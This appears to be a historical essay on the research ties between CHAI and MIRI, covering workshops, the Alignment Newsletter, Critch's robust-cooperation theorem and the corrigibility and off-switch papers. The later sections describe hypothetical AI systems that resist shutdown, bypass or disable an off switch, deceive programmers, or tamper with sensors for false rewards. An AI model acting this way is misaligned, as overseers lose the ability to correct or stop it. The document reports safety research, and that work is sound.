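Russell gives attendance at CHAI's annual workshop as 30 in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it was held online because of the pandemic. CHAI invited professors, graduate students and other researchers with a strong interest in reducing existential risk from AI, along with some newcomers each year. It chose invitees from past participants' recommendations.

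These totals are not broken down by employer, so they don't show how many people came from MIRI, CFAR or BERI. The share must have been limited by 2020. Even if MIRI's small research staff had grown several times over since 2016 and everyone had attended, most of the 150 places would have gone to other people. CHAI invited 24 Chinese participants that year. Four professors with ties to the University of Toronto attended while preparing a $12 million to $24 million proposal for their own institute.

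A drawback of choosing guests by recommendation is that people tend to recommend those they know and agree with. The workshop's fivefold growth is some evidence against a closed circle, since at least 120 of the 2020 participants had not been at the first one, but the newcomers could still have been friends of friends. A little over half of the 2020 participants said that they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That is a high figure for a conference, even allowing for CHAI's selection of people who already cared about the subject.

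CHAI also took its message to people who had not been recommended. Hadfield-Menell organized workshops at the large machine learning conferences in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and Gleave helped organize a social event on AI safety at one of them in 2019. The center's seminar speakers came from Toronto, MIT, Stanford, Duke, OpenAI and elsewhere, but none of the eleven Russell names came from MIRI.

### CFAR's programs and the effective altruists

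CHAI's contact with CFAR came mainly through programs that CFAR ran with MIRI, including a summer program for people considering research on AI. In 2016 it lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on a CFAR retreat, took a two-day course in MIRI's research and then worked together on research problems for three days. By 2018 the program had over 170 applicants for 30 places.

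Filan attended the 2018 program, which ran from late June to mid-July, and explained CHAI's work to the participants. MIRI's interns were there too. MIRI had hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 program, so Filan was describing a university-based alternative to MIRI at an event that partly served MIRI's recruitment. MIRI evidently did not mind, since in a field this small it could benefit from a good researcher even if CHAI hired them.

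CFAR also helped with a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. These lasted four days and took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley, according to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*. The staff, mostly from MIRI and CFAR, taught reasoning techniques loosely similar to CFAR's usual material, along with forecasting and the technical problems of AI safety. MIRI paid for everything, including flights. The last workshop took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

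Several CHAI students and staff acted as "ambassadors" to people who attended these workshops, advising those interested in AI safety. They did the same at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series. At the San Francisco conference in June 2018, Filan talked to people about careers at CHAI. Caroline Jeanmaire, the center's director of strategic research and partnerships, advised six fellows at a related conference in 2020, and Gleave volunteered for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice.

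A student with no contacts in the field could meet a CHAI researcher at a conference, ask how to get started and perhaps apply for an internship a few months later. CHAI in turn met applicants who already cared about the problem. But a center that recruits this way risks hearing mostly from people who have absorbed the same arguments. None of the participants quoted by CHAI or MIRI complained of this, though organizations are unlikely to publish such complaints on their own news pages.

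### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, a doctoral student who joined CHAI in fall 2017, had once run the effective altruism group at Berkeley, according to his biography on the Effective Altruism Forum. In early 2018 he began emailing his colleagues a weekly summary of new work on AI alignment. He opened it to the public on April 9 as the Alignment Newsletter. It also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research that the LessWrong developers launched that year with contributions from MIRI.

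The Alignment Newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year and over 1,700 by September 2020, by which time a team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes how its volunteers had become a team with a formal application process and optional pay. Shah added his own opinion to many of the summaries because he thought authors were biased in favor of their own results. These opinions gave Shah, a CHAI student, unusual influence over what the field read.

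In April 2019 Shah looked up 25 randomly chosen subscribers to the newsletter. He placed four in the existential risk community and identified six as researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject. He could not easily identify another five. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the newsletter reached well beyond the people who met at workshops in Berkeley.

Shah also considered whether the newsletter might make the field more uniform. He thought nearly all the field's researchers read it, so they might adopt a belief because it had appeared there, then grow more confident on finding that everyone else held it too. He was not very worried, because he had repeatedly expressed in the newsletter his general opposition to the view of AI risk associated with Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that view was still common among researchers. He often left out good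 mathematical work of the kind MIRI did because he found it hard to understand, which limited what he could pass on from MIRI to other researchers.

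## People and research problems that passed between MIRI and CHAI

Andrew Critch is the clearest example of a researcher who moved from MIRI to CHAI, and he brought a nearly finished mathematical result with him. CHAI also took up corrigibility, a problem MIRI had introduced, and proposed a partial solution. A MIRI researcher published a criticism of that solution, and CHAI eventually accepted its main point.

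### Andrew Critch's two employers

Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013. He worked on CFAR's courses until the spring of 2014, spent over a year as an algorithmic trader in New York, and joined MIRI as a research fellow in September 2015, according to his *Resume* (2017). That fall he and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who later worked for MIRI, ran a seminar at Berkeley on provability, decision theory and AI, which Critch lists in *Selected papers*.

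Sources differ on when Critch moved from MIRI to CHAI. His résumé lists February 2017 as the start date, and he writes on his website that he worked at CHAI full-time from 2017 to 2021. But MIRI announced only in March 2018 that he had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist. It added that he had previously been on leave to help launch CHAI and BERI, which explains most of the difference. The leave probably also explains why his résumé lists both jobs as current, at 40 hours a week each. He probably worked at CHAI from February 2017 while still formally belonging to MIRI, and gave up his MIRI post about a year later.

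MIRI congratulated Critch and expected him to keep advising its team. It had lost one of its few researchers, but he could now reach people MIRI could not easily reach. In April 2017 he spoke at a retreat for Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science faculty on "AI alignment as the world's top research priority". In the fall of 2018 he and Russell taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence.

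In 2016 he wrote about how one AI system should act for several people with different beliefs and values, and why the weight it gives each person has to shift over time. He developed this work at CHAI with Russell and Nishant Desai, and they published a paper on it at a leading machine learning conference in 2018.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The result Critch brought from MIRI concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

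In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Earlier researchers had found that a program could safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but adding even a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Critch's example, FairBot, instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a set length and defects otherwise.

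Two FairBots cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, although they seem bound to defect because each requires proof that the other will cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove the statement "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The system can prove from their code that if p has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove p, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

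The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program must eventually stop searching for one. Critch proved a version with a limit. He also showed that the programs need not resemble each other, as long as each cooperates when it finds the right kind of proof. Some of these programs cannot be exploited, because they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Russell credits both organizations with the result. By his account, MIRI conjectured it but struggled to formalize it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch developed the formal version at MIRI and then took it through peer review at CHAI. The dates fit this account but suggest that CHAI's part was fairly small. Critch posted the paper in February 2016, six months before CHAI opened, and had submitted it to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* by the time he wrote his résumé a year later. The journal published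 it in 2019.

CHAI gained a line of research from the theorem, which assumes that each program can read all of its opponent's code. Companies would rarely allow their competitors to do this. By 2020 CHAI hoped to make the idea practical with proof-carrying code, which would let an AI system advertise particular properties that others could check.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

MIRI's work on corrigibility reached CHAI through a published paper. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed that a machine with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the machine off or changes the goal. The machine therefore has a reason to resist, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. A corrigible system must accept correction without deceiving its programmers, and it should help keep safety measures such as a shutdown button working.

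Soares and his coauthors concentrated on the shutdown button. They wanted a machine that would shut down when someone pressed the button, but would not try to prevent or cause the press. Any new machines it built should obey the button too, and otherwise it should do its normal job. One approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when told to. If the reward is too small, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is too large, the machine gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. A reward of exactly the right size makes the machine indifferent to the button, but the researchers knew of no solution that met all their conditions.

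They also doubted that making the machine uncertain about its goal would be enough. If programmers told it to maximize people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when the programmers tried to stop it from drugging people.

CHAI nevertheless tried making the robot uncertain about what a person values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cited MIRI's shutdown problem and modeled it differently. In its model, a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing its plan and letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

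A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). The robot does not know U in advance, so it has to compare averages, written E:

- Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].
- Deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0), because the robot acts if the average value of the action is positive and otherwise switches itself off.

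In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the person blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. Deferring loses its advantage when e reaches 0.4.

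The result is different for a robot that is certain, perhaps wrongly, that U is +10. It expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from deferring:

| Chance that the person errs | Uncertain robot: act | Uncertain robot: defer | Certain robot: act | Certain robot: defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

As Hadfield-Menell had warned at MIRI's colloquium, a robot that is certain of its objective has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. If the person tries to switch it off, the robot will attribute this to human error.

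Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They also found that a robot that is more uncertain than it should be is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

This was an advance on indifference, because the robot has a positive reason to keep its off switch. But it has that reason only if it treats the person's decision as information about U rather than as a random event. The game also gives the robot no other way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

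### Ryan Carey's reply

Ryan Carey replied that the robot's reason to defer can vanish if its programmers have made a mistake. He wrote the reply at MIRI, although the conference version, Carey (2018), lists him at Ought, another AI safety organization. MIRI's announcement of the reply, *New paper*, calls him an assistant research fellow. MIRI supported the research, and Soares commented on drafts. In September 2017 MIRI reported that Carey was leaving to work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

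*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a game in which a robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to a person, or a risky one, worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The person knows which case applies and gives the robot orders. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's program has a sign error that makes it count the −50 as a gain of 54.

A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if she tells it to shut down. The robot is faulty and the action is harmful 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she orders.

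Carey then tried forcing the robot to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can now order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will bypass the point at which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes a properly working robot shut down too, so it does nothing useful. Carey also tried a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect. This worked when avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but failed when avoiding it brought a gain of 0.01. These difficulties in CHAI's model were the ones Soares and his coauthors had found in 2015.

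Smitha Milli and her coauthors at CHAI had already suggested, as a safeguard, that a robot should follow orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it should defer from then on. Carey described a robot that passes this test even though it cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the person repeatedly choose the good action but records the two as the same, so it then repeatedly carries out the bad one.

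Carey chose his numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often such errors would occur. But CHAI's theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are correctly specified, and a shutdown button is meant for cases in which something else has gone wrong. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system were faulty. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within CHAI's framework.

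The off-switch paper had warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and had left the effects of a wrong model for later work. In 2020 Russell accepted that the paper did not fully solve the problem. A robot with wrong initial beliefs could become convinced that it knew human preferences perfectly and resist shutdown. He still thought that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made its assumptions easier to discuss. That year Critch and David Krueger also cited Carey's result in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a CHAI report that took its definition of corrigibility from MIRI's paper.

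Later research has settled more questions about the off-switch game than about how to build a corrigible machine. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this depends on only five statistics. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings MIRI supported.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a robot can learn by watching someone behave normally. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and the person then takes an action that is the only best choice under one goal and one of two equally good choices under the other. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the robot can be only two-thirds sure of the first goal. The person may have to act differently to make the goal clear. MIRI's conditions from 2015 are still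 in use, and Nayebi (2026) restated them as the definition of corrigibility at a workshop in January.

### Publishing and nondisclosure

CHAI published its work on the off switch at a major AI conference because it wanted mainstream researchers to adopt its model. Russell believed that solutions were useless if the field ignored them, and that most researchers would keep the standard model until they saw convincing evidence that CHAI's could replace it. The center also put most of the technical material from its main papers into the 2020 edition of his textbook. It openly aimed to reduce existential risk, partly to make it easier for other researchers to publish and seek funding for work with the same aim.

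In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI had begun new research that combined theory with software experiments to find foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than those of current machine learning.

MIRI adopted the policy partly because it no longer saw outreach as its job. Soares thought most work motivated by AI safety already went into influencing the field, and that MIRI should spend its time on the problem itself. He also thought MIRI's early ideas were of little use to others. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's insights into equations. He thought academic papers suited this work badly because there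 was no AI venue for reporting that researchers had become slightly less confused about something.

He was also concerned that a better understanding of how to align AI might help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI's results had little practical use, but that nobody could predict which ideas might follow from a result five or ten years later. Probability theory, for example, cannot classify pictures on its own, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. Researchers who worried about this had been holding back their own thinking, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. That evidence came from MIRI's own staff, including Soares, and the policy made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the research had improved.

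Soares expected substantial drawbacks from keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, get feedback from other scientists, and collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems. CHAI could also lose access to research it might build on. It had been able to build on MIRI's work in "Corrigibility" because MIRI had published it, including the approaches that failed.

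The policy did not cover everything. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which reported the decision, also pointed readers to a public account by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard models of AI, including those CHAI used, usually treat a machine's thinking as separate from its environment. But a real machine runs on hardware that other things, and possibly the machine itself, can alter.

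By September 2020 CHAI had taken an interest in this problem too. Russell noted that an embedded machine might tamper with its own sensors to give itself false rewards, but it might also make its workings easier to read so that people would trust it more. He thought that a full theory of provably beneficial AI would need a better account of such agents, and wrote that CHAI hoped to collaborate with MIRI on one. He did not name a joint project or a start date in his report.
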